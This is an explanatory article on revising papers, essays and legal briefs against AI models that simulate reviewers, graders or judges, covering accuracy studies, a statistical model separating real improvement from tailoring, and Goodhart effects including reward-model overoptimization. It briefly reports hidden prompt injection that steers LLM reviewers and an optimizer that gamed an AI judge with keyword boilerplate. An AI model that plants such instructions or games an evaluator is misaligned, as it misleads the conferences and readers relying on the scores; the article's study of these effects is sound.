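# When AI assistants help users optimize work against a simulated evaluator

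## What pre-screening against a simulated evaluator is

Pre-screening means testing a piece of work on an AI model of its future judge, and usually revising it, before submitting it to the actual judge. Researchers do this with papers, and students do it with essays. The model is normally a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that a developer has set up to predict the judge's score or comments.

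PaperReview.ai, a free website for researchers, is a typical case of pre-screening. *Tech Overview*, by Jiang and Ng, traces the site to a conversation with a student whose paper had been rejected six times in three years. The student relied on comments from peer review, in which other researchers assess a paper for a journal or conference, to revise the paper, and each round took roughly six months. The website gives feedback much faster. An author uploads a draft and may name the venue it is intended for, and the program searches for related work and produces a review. If the venue is the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, the author also gets a predicted score from 1 to 10. Suppose the score is 5. The author gives the review to a chatbot, asks for a revision that addresses the criticisms, checks the result and uploads it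 again. The new score is 6. The author can repeat this many times before submitting the paper to ICLR.

Four parties take part. The user is the person whose work is at stake, here the author. The assistant is the AI system that helps with the revision, here the chatbot. The simulated evaluator is the AI model that predicts the judge's response, and the real evaluator is the person, institution or AI system whose decision counts. Their dealings form a loop:

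1. The user gives the simulated evaluator a draft, and often some description of the judge, such as a conference's name or a teacher's marking scheme.
2. The simulated evaluator returns comments, a predicted score, or both.
3. The user and the assistant revise the draft in response.
4. The user submits the new version to the simulated evaluator, keeps it if the predicted score has risen, and otherwise tries something else.
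5. When the score looks high enough, or the deadline arrives, the user sends the work to the real evaluator.

The real evaluator has no part in the first four steps, so anything the user and the assistant learn in those steps is about the simulated evaluator. A single chatbot can serve as both assistant and simulated evaluator, and the user can leave all the revising to the assistant. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) built a version of the loop, costing about 25 cents a paper, in which one LLM rewrote a paper in response to an AI review and AI reviewers then scored the result, with no human check in between.

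### Improvement and tailoring

Evaluations are meant to measure quality, which for a research paper means sound work and clear reporting. Nobody can measure quality directly, so institutions use a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as a review score. A simulated score is one step further from quality because it estimates the score a reviewer would give.

Evaluators also have quirks, such as a liking for confident adjectives, that move their scores without a matching change in quality. Changing work to suit these quirks is called tailoring, as distinct from improvement, which raises the quality of the work. Suppose a paper reports a better way to train a model based on a single run, and the simulated evaluator's main complaint is thin evidence. The author could repeat the experiment ten times and report how much the results vary, which is an improvement even if the reported gain shrinks. Or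 the assistant could change "gains" to "robust and consistent gains" in the abstract, which is tailoring because the evidence is as thin as before. Either edit might raise the predicted score.

The second edit is close to what LLMs do in practice. Baumann and colleagues compared papers before and after automatic rewriting and found that the rewritten versions had more words of emphasis ("strong", "robust") and more hedges ("may", "suggests"). AI reviewers also gave the rewritten versions higher scores, but comparing word counts can't show which changes raised them.

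A more exact definition is available. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, write V(x) for the score that a consensus of expert, responsible human reviewers would give a manuscript x, and f(x) for the score an AI reviewer gives it. In their terms, a revision from x to x′ is tailoring when

f(x′) ≫ f(x) while |V(x′) − V(x)| ≤ ε,

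where ε is a small allowance for the noise in human reviewing. An improvement raises V. This is clean on paper and awkward to apply, because V is itself a human judgement, and a hypothetical one; no independent record of a paper's true quality exists to check it against. Experimenters mostly get round the difficulty by limiting what the revision may touch. If a rewrite leaves the methods, data and results as they were (a presentation-only revision), then whatever happened to the score, the research did not get better.

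Even so, the boundary is sometimes unclear. A revision that changes only the presentation can still improve the work somewhat, because a clearer abstract helps every reader and clarity is part of what reviewers should assess.

Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it, is much older than LLMs. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote *Problems of Monetary Management* for a Sydney conference in July 1975 and later reprinted it (1984). The paper is about the United Kingdom's troubled attempts to manage its money supply after 1971. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers, credits it with the first reference to the law.

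### Tools already in use

PaperReview.ai is one of several such services. bioRxiv (2025), in *q.e.d Science*, announced that biologists who post papers on its server before peer review can send them directly to q.e.d Science, an AI review service that looks for gaps between claims and evidence and typically produces a report within about half an hour. bioRxiv said thousands of scientists were already using the service. For everyday writing, Grammarly, in *Predict your impact with Reader Reactions*, advertises an agent that predicts how a chosen reader, such as a boss, professor or client, will respond to a draft. Grammarly's AI Grader gives students an estimated grade, based on the course's marking scheme, to guide their revisions.

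It is harder to establish how many people pre-screen. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, supposes that most authors will probably ask an LLM for a review before they submit a paper, but this is an informed guess that is not based on a survey.

### When the real evaluator is also an AI

Peer reviewers increasingly use AI themselves, sometimes with official approval, so a "simulated evaluator" in peer review may be a machine imitating a person who also uses one.

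The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave that approval for its 2026 conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers added one AI review, labelled as such, to each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review. The system produced them all in less than a day, at under a dollar a paper. In October 2026, *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) still called it the largest deployment to date. The AI only advised the real evaluators. Each paper also had at least two human reviews, and the AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewer. Among the committee members who answered a survey, only 13.8% agreed that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of a paper, while 55.6% disagreed.

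Unofficial use probably matters more. Emi works for Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, and ran one of its detectors on the public reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026. It classed 15,899 of them, or 21%, as fully AI-generated, and found some AI involvement in more than half. False alarms are unlikely to explain the 21% figure, although Pangram has an interest in large numbers. Emi ran the same detector on ICLR reviews from 2022 as a control, and it classed no fully human review as fully AI-generated. The organisers of another large machine-learning conference, NeurIPS (2026), cite internal and external audits that put Pangram's false-positive rate below 0.1%. Those audits may not have covered the newer model that Emi used, but even a 1% error rate would produce fewer than 800 false alarms among the roughly 75,800 ICLR 2026 reviews.

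An author's chance of getting at least one AI-generated review is higher than 21%, because each paper gets several reviews. Using the same labels, Baumann and colleagues analysed 8,015 papers that had at least one AI-generated review and at least one other, about 41% of the 19,490 papers under review.

The verdict in an AI-written review may still be the reviewer's own, with a chatbot supplying only the wording. Emi doubts that this is what usually happens, because scores rose with the amount of AI in the review, and help with wording alone should leave the average score unchanged. The inference is reasonable but not secure, since reviewers who have a chatbot write for them could be more lenient or busier than those who don't.

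Authors also cannot assume that a human will read their work just because a conference bans reviewers from using LLMs. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports on an experiment at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference with more than 17,000 reviewers. The organisers banned some reviewers from all LLM use and allowed others limited help, assigning a subset of them at random. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of respondents under the ban said they had used an LLM anyway. Only 1,486 people responded, under a tenth of the reviewers, so the true share could be higher or lower.

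Tailoring a draft to a simulated evaluator's quirks helps only if the real evaluator has the same quirks. Suppose the simulated evaluator overrates papers with "robust" in the abstract. If the real evaluator is a specialist without that bias, adding the word raises the draft's simulated score but not its score at the conference. If the real evaluator is the same model, adding the word raises both scores. A quirk that both evaluators have is called a shared quirk, and the more similar the two evaluators are, the more quirks they will share.

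The simulated evaluator can be very close to the real one. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the AAAI system ran on GPT-5, an OpenAI model that any author could also use. The match was imperfect because the organisers had built a multi-stage process around the model, with web search and tools for running code. A reviewer who quietly pastes a paper into a commercial chatbot adds none of these, and may well be using the same product that the author used on the same paper a few weeks earlier.

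Different models resemble one another too. On a sample of 60 ICLR papers, Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores (1 would be perfect agreement, 0 none). On its own, this is weak evidence of shared quirks, because AI reviewers might also agree by catching the same real errors that humans miss. Li and colleagues tested this more directly by rewording abstracts to raise one model's score while leaving the rest of each paper alone. They found that other models' scores could rise as well, which better research can't explain because only the wording had changed.

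The same closeness also helps honest users, because a simulated evaluator that resembles the real one shows them the objections they will face, including the valid ones.

### Pre-screening and hidden instructions

Authors can also influence an AI reviewer more crudely, by planting instructions in the document that human readers will not notice. Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Are We There Yet?* that such hidden text could steer LLM reviewers towards favourable reviews. Computer scientists call this prompt injection, and most conferences forbid it. Under the ICML 2026 call for papers, which Baumann and colleagues quote, it can lead to desk rejection, meaning that the organisers reject the paper without review.

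The same call allows authors to use LLMs for help with writing and research, so pre-screening and most tailoring are permitted. Baumann and colleagues note that an author could have a paper rewritten to raise its AI scores without breaking any conference policy then in place. Some organisers encourage pre-screening. ICLR (2026) offered authors a week of private feedback from a Google AI tool before they submitted papers for its 2027 conference, and promised that reviewers would not see the feedback.

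Enforcement would be difficult even if the rules changed. A hidden instruction leaves evidence in the file and has no innocent purpose, but Li and colleagues judge tailored wording, which every reader can see, hard to distinguish from ordinary scientific editing. An editor who reads "robust" in an abstract can't tell whether the author believed it was accurate or kept it because it raised the simulated evaluator's score.

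General rules on honesty prohibit some of the worst cases. ICLR 2026 required authors to disclose LLM use, held them responsible for the output, and prohibited false or misleading claims, whether or not an LLM produced them. An assistant that raises the predicted score by overstating a result therefore puts its user in breach of these rules, but one that achieves the same increase by changing the tone does not.

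## How simulated evaluators are built and how well they predict real ones

A predicted score is useful only if the simulated evaluator resembles the real one, and that depends partly on how its developer built it. Developers use three main methods and often combine them.

The easiest way to build a simulated evaluator is prompting, which means giving a general-purpose LLM written instructions along with the work. The instructions might include a marking scheme (a rubric), a conference's reviewing guidelines, or a persona such as a strict senior reviewer. Prompting leaves the model unchanged, and anyone with a chatbot can do it in a few minutes.

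Fitting takes more effort because the developer has to collect earlier submissions with the scores or verdicts that real evaluators gave them, then adjust the simulated evaluator until its output matches those results as closely as possible. Machine-learning researchers can get this data easily because ICLR makes its reviews public.

A developer can also add information about a named evaluator, such as a professor's syllabuses or a judge's earlier rulings, to predict that person's response instead of a typical reviewer's.

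### PaperReview.ai, step by step

PaperReview.ai combines prompting with fitting. As Jiang and Ng describe it, the program converts the uploaded paper to text and checks that it is an academic paper. It then writes broad and narrow search queries to find competing methods, other papers on the same problem and papers that use related techniques. It runs these queries on arXiv, an archive of research papers, and selects the most relevant results. For each result, it either keeps the abstract or has an LLM summarise the full text. It then uses a template to write a review based on the draft and this background material. Because of the search step, Jiang and Ng expect better reviews in fields such as AI, where researchers post their work freely, than in other fields.

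The LLM does not choose the overall score directly. It rates the paper on seven dimensions: originality, the importance of the question, support for the claims, soundness of the experiments, clarity, value to other researchers, and how well the paper places itself among earlier work. A linear regression, which is a weighted sum, turns the seven sub-scores into one number:

predicted score = b₀ + b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + … + b₇s₇

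Here s₁ to s₇ are the sub-scores and the b's are constants. To find the constants, Jiang and Ng drew 300 ICLR 2025 submissions at random and dropped three withdrawn ones that had no human scores. They fitted the formula to the human scores of 150 papers and tested it on the other 147, because a formula tends to predict the data it was fitted to better than new data.

A weighted sum counts each merit separately, so if clarity has a positive weight, an extra point for clarity raises the predicted score by the same amount whether the experiments are sound or worthless. A human reviewer who found a fatal flaw would probably give no credit for clearer prose.

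### What 0.42 and 0.75 mean

Jiang and Ng report two measures of accuracy. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order in which two evaluators place the same papers. If there are no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of papers and d is the difference between a paper's two ranks. Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders give about 0, and opposite orders give −1. If two evaluators rank four papers and disagree only about which is first and which is second, ρ is 0.8.

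On the test papers, the AI score had a rank correlation of 0.42 with one human reviewer's score, compared with 0.41 between two human reviewers. Jiang and Ng conclude that the tool is approaching human-level performance. The difference of 0.01 is meaningless, because with 147 papers chance could shift a correlation of this size by about 0.14 in either direction. Agreement between human reviewers is also a low standard, since two ICLR reviewers often rank papers quite differently.

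Matching one reviewer is also much easier than predicting the consensus among reviewers. Suppose each reviewer's score is the consensus plus independent noise. If two such scores have a correlation of 0.41, each would have a correlation of about √0.41, or 0.64, with the consensus. A perfect predictor of the consensus would therefore score about 0.64 on this test, well above 0.42.

The other measure, AUC (area under the curve), shows how well a score predicts acceptance. It is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor gives 1. The AI score had an AUC of 0.75, and a single human reviewer's score had an AUC of 0.84.

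Jiang and Ng point out that the human score has an unfair advantage because the conference used it in making the decision. If a careless reviewer gives a good paper a 3 and the committee rejects the paper partly for that reason, the 3 counts as a successful prediction even though it helped cause the rejection. The AI score had no influence on the decision, so a fairer comparison would use a human reviewer whose score the committee never saw.

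### Tests on more papers

Larger tests support the finding that one AI score is about as informative as one human score. Mueller (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes*, compared LLM reviews with recorded human reviews of 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. Individual LLM scores agreed with human reviewers as well as other humans did. The low correlation that Baumann and colleagues found between AI and human scores is consistent with this, because the human reviewers in their data agreed with one another no better.

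Panels of AI reviewers did worse than their size would suggest. Averaging several opinions helps when the reviewers make different mistakes, but Mueller found that the LLMs' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers. A panel of eight LLMs scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 humans would. Even with their comments pooled, the eight missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised. An author therefore gains less from consulting additional chatbots than from consulting additional colleagues.

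A model fitted to past decisions can predict new ones better than a prompted model. In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) trained models on past acceptance decisions. The version that reads page images reached an AUC of 0.759 on ICLR papers, compared with 0.693 for GPT-5.5, a general-purpose OpenAI model. On 678 papers from ICLR 2025, its scores also correlated with later citations about as well as human review scores did, though only at about 0.25.

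A fitted evaluator can predict acceptance this well without understanding the research. In *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, Yang and Wang (2026) started with a much simpler program, trained on 21,141 of the PaperScorer papers. It used word frequencies and counts of features such as figures, equations and citations, and could not follow an argument. Its AUC was 0.700, compared with 0.720 for a three-billion-parameter PaperScorer language model on the same 1,667 test papers. Much of what predicts acceptance is apparently in a paper's surface features, which an author can change without doing more research.

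Tests on past papers can also overstate an LLM's accuracy if its training data included the papers or news of their acceptance. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) checked for this by asking a model without web access whether it recognised a paper's title and whether any venue had accepted the paper.

### How far to trust the number itself

Neither rank correlation nor AUC measures whether scores are too high or too low overall. An evaluator that gave every paper two points too many could still have a perfect rank correlation, but it would badly mislead users about their chances.

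Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, measured how far LLMs' scores for papers were, on average, from the mean human score. They used 984 papers submitted for the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), about a third of them rejected. Five LLMs scored the papers from 1 to 5, each under five different prompts. The best model, with its best prompt, was off by an average of 0.70 points, more than the 0.64-point error from guessing 2.5 for every paper.

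Guessing the same score for every paper doesn't separate good papers from bad ones, but the guess is rarely far wrong when most scores lie near the middle of the scale. The LLMs could tell papers apart to some extent. Their best correlation with human scores was 0.276, compared with 0.312 between human reviewers. That comparison favoured the LLMs, though, because the researchers matched each AI score with the closest human review of that paper. So a predicted 3.5 is poor evidence that reviewers will give 3.5, even if papers with higher predictions do somewhat better on average.

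The wording of the prompt mattered a great deal. The five prompts ranged from a one-line request to detailed ACL guidelines plus the persona of a demanding senior reviewer. On accepted papers, GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest error of any model with its best prompt (0.58) but the highest on average across all five (0.89). No prompt was best throughout, and the one-line request did surprisingly well. Hatzel and colleagues could identify the best prompt because they had the human scores, but an author pre-screening a new paper doesn't have those scores.

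The choice of model can matter even more. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six AI reviewers rated the same 150 papers, and their average ratings ranged from 3.95 to 8.43. The strictest rated 7% of the papers "weak accept" or higher, while the most lenient rated 99% that high. For comparison, ICLR 2026 accepted 27.4% of its valid submissions.

The same problem appears outside machine learning. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had four LLMs review 200 published articles from journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of them, and another for all of them. Hamroun then planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each manuscript. The models caught between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws, so a harsh review can still miss a paper's most serious problem.

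### Differences between runs

The same model with the same prompt can score an unchanged paper differently on a second run, because LLMs usually generate text with some randomness. Hatzel and colleagues ran three open-weight models (models that anyone can download) three times on each paper. In 36.9% of cases at least one of the three scores differed from the others, and in 20% the scores were more than half a point apart. These are averages, and the rate ranged from about 9% of papers to about 85% depending on the combination of model and prompt.

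Newer models are not fully consistent either. For *Can We Believe AI Peer Review?* (2026), Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland had several models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports that the most consistent model, OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for just over 30%. Depending on the model, the ten scores were within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers.

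Voss regards this as a failure at a reviewer's most basic task. That seems too harsh if an author only wants a rough idea of a paper's standing. The problem is more serious in the revision loop, where the author keeps a change because the score rose from 5 to 6, since the score can rise that much without any change to the paper.

In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), LLMs wrote data science projects, graded them and revised them over several rounds. With GPT-6 Sol as grader, 29% of the score changes in the third round were smaller than the typical difference between its repeated scores for the same work. The figure was 40% for GPT-6 Luna and 76% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, though Gemini's scores were often already at the maximum.

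Averaging several runs reduces this noise but does not remove a consistent bias. Jev was the most generous reviewer in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* and among the most consistent. It rated almost every paper worth accepting, and its two ratings of a paper differed in only 5% of cases.

### Simulating a particular person

Grammarly's AI Grader tries to account for who will mark an essay. The student submits the text and can add a rubric and assignment details. Barker (2025), in *Grammarly Revisited*, a hands-on review for Carleton College, found that the student can also enter the class section and the instructor's name. The program then searches the web for public information such as syllabuses, past assignments and student reviews of the instructor. According to Grammarly's *Predict your grade with AI Grader*, the predicted grade changes in real time as the student applies or dismisses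 suggestions.

Grammarly is more cautious in its instructions than in its advertising. It tells students in the *AI Grader user guide* that the tool is not a "replica" of their professor and that they should not treat its grade as a direct prediction of their professor's. Without a rubric, the tool gives a general assessment of argument, readability and delivery.

Barker's experience suggests why the caution is necessary. The simulated feedback was often based on how much the essay engaged with the instructor's research specialty. If the instructor was an expert on Russian literature, an essay on Shakespeare might lose marks for not mentioning Tolstoy. Public information about a professor's research shows very little about how that professor marks. Barker did not compare predicted grades with real ones, so the review can't show how often the tool goes wrong. A student who followed such advice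 would be tailoring the essay to a preference that the real evaluator may not have, and could end up with a worse essay and a lower mark.

Court judges leave a much larger public record, and several companies sell predictions based on it. Axios' *AI tells lawyers how judges are likely to rule* (2023) describes Pre/Dicta, a service that uses around 120 data points, including a judge's law school, net worth and past treatment of large law firms. Its chief executive claimed 86% accuracy, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate it would be to always predict the most common ruling. None of these example data points concerns the text of a brief, the written argument a lawyer submits. A predictor that relied only on such facts would give the same forecast however the lawyer rewrote the argument, so it would be useless for pre-screening drafts.

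Other products deal with the argument itself. LawFuel's *Lawyers Built This AI to Read Judges' Minds* describes Bench IQ, which produces reports on how a particular judge reasons, and says that four of the five largest American law firms use it. The vendor of *Judge AI* encourages lawyers to match the structure of a brief to the judge and to echo the judge's own language. Citing a judge's earlier rulings is ordinary advocacy and may strengthen the argument, but copying the judge's phrasing because judges supposedly like their own words is tailoring. Artificial Lawyer's *pick your ai judges give them a spin* (2026) reports on a service for simulated hearings, in which lawyers upload a brief and practise in front of a choice of AI judges.

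Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) ran an independent test of simulated judges in *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, using transcripts from 62 cases argued before the US Supreme Court in 2024. They gave an LLM the facts of a case, the legal question and the argument so far, and asked it to write what a named justice would say next. They built eight simulators from five models released in 2024 and 2025. Some could also search the case files and look up the justice's voting record.

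Human raters saw two responses at a time, either from two simulators or from a simulator and the real transcript, and chose the more realistic one. Across all these comparisons, four of the eight simulators had higher win rates (49% to 56%) than the justices' actual words (41%). These win rates don't show that the simulators outperformed the justices, because some of the real remarks concerned courtroom logistics and none of the raters had argued before an appeals court. Five of the eight simulators touched on more than 60% of the legal issues raised in the real hearings, but the best simulator covered every part of an issue only 41% of the time.

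The simulated justices were also too easy on the lawyers in some respects. Zhang and colleagues altered some transcripts so that the lawyer was rude, made political remarks the justice would probably dislike, or conceded the case and began arguing for the other side. The simulators objected to the rudeness less than 40% of the time and to the other two less than 10% of the time. A lawyer practicing with one could therefore concede the case and hear no objection.

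It is also unclear how much the simulators captured about individual justices. Describing a justice's legal philosophy and political leaning, rather than giving only the justice's name, did not noticeably change the tone of the questions. One model did ask more neutral questions as Chief Justice Roberts than as Justice Alito, which matches earlier research on them. But the experiment tested questions, not votes, so it does not show whether a lawyer could use a simulator to find out which version of an argument would persuade a particular justice.

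### Accuracy on revised work

The same gap affects the accuracy figures for peer review. Jiang and Ng derived PaperReview.ai's scoring formula from ICLR 2025 reviews and tested the tool on papers from that conference, so the papers' authors could not have revised them against the formula. Telling a strong paper from a weak one is also a different task from telling which of two drafts of the same paper is better, because two drafts may differ only in a few sentences, while strong and weak papers may differ in their ideas, experiments and writing.

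Yang and Wang compared ranking different papers with choosing among rewrites of the same paper. Their simple word-counting program and one of the PaperScorer models ranked 198 ICLR papers similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.72. They then had an LLM write up to 24 alternative versions of individual paragraphs in each paper, and used automatic checks to exclude versions that changed the facts or the strength of the claims. The same two evaluators' agreement on which rewrites raised a paper's score was −0.008, effectively none. Rewrites chosen with the word-counting program did no better on the PaperScorer score than rewrites chosen at random. Even two PaperScorer models built from the same underlying LLM had a correlation of 0.60 on the original papers and only 0.05 on the rewrites.

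These small rewrites typically moved the PaperScorer models' scores by 1.0 to 1.4 points out of 100, and adding a single space to the text moved them about half as much. Evaluators also agreed poorly about larger changes when the Auckland researchers tested revisions of whole papers. In the results, which Yang and Wang quote, AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.804 on the original papers, but the gains they gave to the revised versions had a correlation of only 0.085 to 0.415.

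The two comparisons show that AI evaluators can agree on finished papers and still agree little on revisions. Yang and Wang therefore recommend testing a revision tool against its intended evaluator on the kind of edits the tool will select. Because both comparisons are between AI evaluators, they do not measure how well a simulated gain predicts a human reviewer's response.

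## Why a higher simulated score need not mean better work

If a revised draft scores higher than the original, the score alone does not show why. A simple model separates the possible reasons. Write a draft's simulated score S and its real score R as

S = q + b + e

R = q + b′ + e′

Here q is the draft's quality, in points on the reviewing scale. The terms b and b′ are the points that each evaluator's quirks add or remove, which stay the same each time that evaluator scores the draft. The terms e and e′ are noise, which changes from one review to the next. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, uses much the same breakdown for hiring panels, grant committees and juries of AI judges. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to AI judges that score a language model's answers during training.

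A revision can raise S in four ways, with different effects on the real decision:

- Quality rises. The real score rises by the same amount, and deserves to.
- The revision suits a shared quirk. The real score rises too, and a conference may accept a paper it would otherwise have rejected.
- The revision suits a quirk that only the simulated evaluator has. The real score, and so the decision, stays as it was.
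- The noise happens to be favourable. A second review of the same draft would, on average, erase the gain.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a clear case of tailoring. An automatic optimizer rewrote an AI system's instructions to raise the system's score from an AI judge. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords, and the optimizer raised the scores by making every explanation open with meaningless boilerplate full of those keywords.

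### A worked example

Suppose an assistant writes 20 versions of an abstract, all of equal quality, and the author keeps the one with the highest simulated score. Li and colleagues usually tried 20 rewrites per paper, though in five rounds of four rather than a single batch. Suppose also that the quirk term and the noise term follow independent bell curves, each with an illustrative standard deviation of 0.5 points.

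The sum of the two terms has a standard deviation of √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.71. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning draft scores about 1.87 × 0.71 = 1.32 points more than a typical one. Each term contributes in proportion to its variance, and the variances are equal, so the quirk and the noise each account for 0.66 points.

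The noise part disappears on re-review. How much of the quirk part remains depends on the real evaluator. If the real evaluator's quirk term has the same spread as the simulated evaluator's and a correlation of 0.5 with it, half of the 0.66 carries over, and the real score rises by 0.33 even though quality has not changed.

An author who knows that scores are noisy might have each draft reviewed six times and average the results. That is a sensible way to learn where a paper stands, but averaging divides the variance of the noise by six and does not reduce the quirk. The visible gain falls to about 1.01 points, while the part that comes from the quirk rises to 0.86. The real score now goes up by 0.43 instead of 0.33. More precise feedback makes tailoring more effective because the author is more likely to pick the draft that best suits the quirk.

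As with Mueller's panels, adding other models helps less when their errors are correlated. If k evaluators have quirks with variance σ² and a correlation of ρ with one another, the variance of their average quirk is

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k],

which never falls below ρσ² however many evaluators the author adds. In Arbuzov's example, twelve evaluators with ρ = 0.9 remove bias only about as well as 1.1 independent ones would, while their averaged noise falls to 0.29 of a single evaluator's.

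So far the drafts have all been equally good. Suppose now that their quality varies a little, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, as it might if some abstracts are clearer than others. The table shows the average result in each case, in rounded points.

| Spread of quality | Reviews per draft | Visible gain | From quality | From quirk | From noise | Rise in real score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
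| 0 | 1 | 1.32 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 6 | 1.01 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.37 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 1.08 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.54 |

With one review per draft, better quality accounts for 0.10 of the 1.37 points, or about 7%. With six reviews, it accounts for 12%. Someone who could see quality directly would have chosen a draft 0.37 points better than average, so even with six reviews, choosing drafts with the simulated evaluator achieves only about a third of the available improvement.

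Averaging reviews raises the quality part and the quirk part by the same proportion. The variance of the quirk is about six times that of quality (0.25 against 0.04), so the author gets about six points of tailoring for each point of improvement, whether there is one review or a hundred. Trying more drafts doesn't change this ratio either, because every part of the gain grows by the same proportion. With 200 rewrites, the factor of 1.87 becomes about 2.75. To get a better ratio, the author has to make revisions that differ more in quality or use an evaluator with smaller quirks.

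### What repeated rounds add

An author who keeps each new draft that scores higher than the last can make a paper worse while every accepted change looks like an improvement. Suppose each rewrite lowers quality by 0.1 points, the evaluator has no quirks, and the author gets one fresh review of each version, with a noise of 0.5 points as before. The worse version still scores higher about 44% of the time. After 20 rounds the paper has lost almost 0.9 points on average, even though every change the author accepted came with a higher score.

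Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied this keep-if-better rule by having LLMs rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving school mathematics problems. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of test questions. Hu and Tang then measured accuracy on 600 questions not used in the selection.

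The first rewrite often helped because the starting instruction was a single sentence. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were better than the version they were meant to replace. In the main experiment, the final score on the selection questions exceeded accuracy on the held-out questions by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 selection questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. These tasks had right answers, so the error came mainly from the small sample of questions, and a larger sample reduced it. More reviews from the same AI evaluator would not similarly reduce error caused by that evaluator's quirks.

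Reusing an old score can also cause what Hu and Tang call lock-in. If a draft that deserves a 5 gets a lucky 6 and the author never has it reviewed again, later drafts must beat the 6. This protects the author from some bad changes but may also lead them to reject good ones. Hu and Tang's results are consistent with lock-in, although they did not isolate it as the cause.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

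The worked example shows one way a proxy can diverge from its goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four can occur in pre-screening, often together.

The worked example shows the regressional effect, in which the highest-scoring draft has, on average, a score that is too high. This can happen even when the author means well and the evaluator is unbiased, and Manheim and Garrabrant regard it as unavoidable with any inexact measure. The effect is fairly harmless. If noise and quirks are independent of quality and follow bell curves, the top-scoring draft is still the best choice, and the author's only mistake is to expect too much of it.

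An extremal effect occurs when revision pushes a paper outside the range in which the proxy worked. Suppose that past papers with more citations tended to be better, because authors who had read little wrote thin papers. A simulated evaluator fitted to those papers would raise the score for each added citation. That might be reasonable up to 80 citations, but if no past paper had 300, the data contain no evidence about such a paper. An assistant that keeps adding citations as long as the score rises will still reach 300. The score may be misleading there because the evaluator's formula is too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a curve, or because the relationship between citations and quality changes at the extreme.

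Even well inside the normal range, a score can rise without the work improving if it rewards a feature that accompanies quality but doesn't cause it. Well-organised code often accompanies sound research because careful researchers produce both. A conference that used tidy code to choose among finished papers would therefore choose better ones on average. But if an assistant tidies the code of a careless study, the study is as careless as before. The correlation helps with selecting papers but not with improving them. A simulated evaluator fitted to past reviews contains many such correlations, and an author who revises against it treats them as advice on how to improve the paper.

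The adversarial effect involves someone whose aims differ from the evaluator's. For example, a conference wants good papers, while an author wants an acceptance. An author who knows that the conference relies on AI reviews can select drafts for whatever raises AI reviewers' scores, and the conference will then select those drafts. When the evaluator creates the incentive, Manheim and Garrabrant compare the situation to the story, possibly a legend, of British officials in India who paid a bounty for dead cobras until people began to breed them. A conference that rewarded authors for admitting limitations could have a similar problem, since an assistant can easily supply limitations that are harmless to admit.

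### When more optimization makes things worse

Regressional effects alone can make a gain smaller than expected, but they cannot turn it into a loss. The best-known measurements of a loss come from research on training chatbots. Developers often train a reward model, an AI model that predicts which of two answers people will prefer, and then adjust the chatbot to score well on it. The reward model plays the same role as a simulated evaluator.

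Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when optimization against a proxy goes too far. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences and optimized answers against the proxies. One method was best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Choosing the highest-scoring of 20 abstracts is the same procedure.

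The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed the curve

gold score = d(α − βd),

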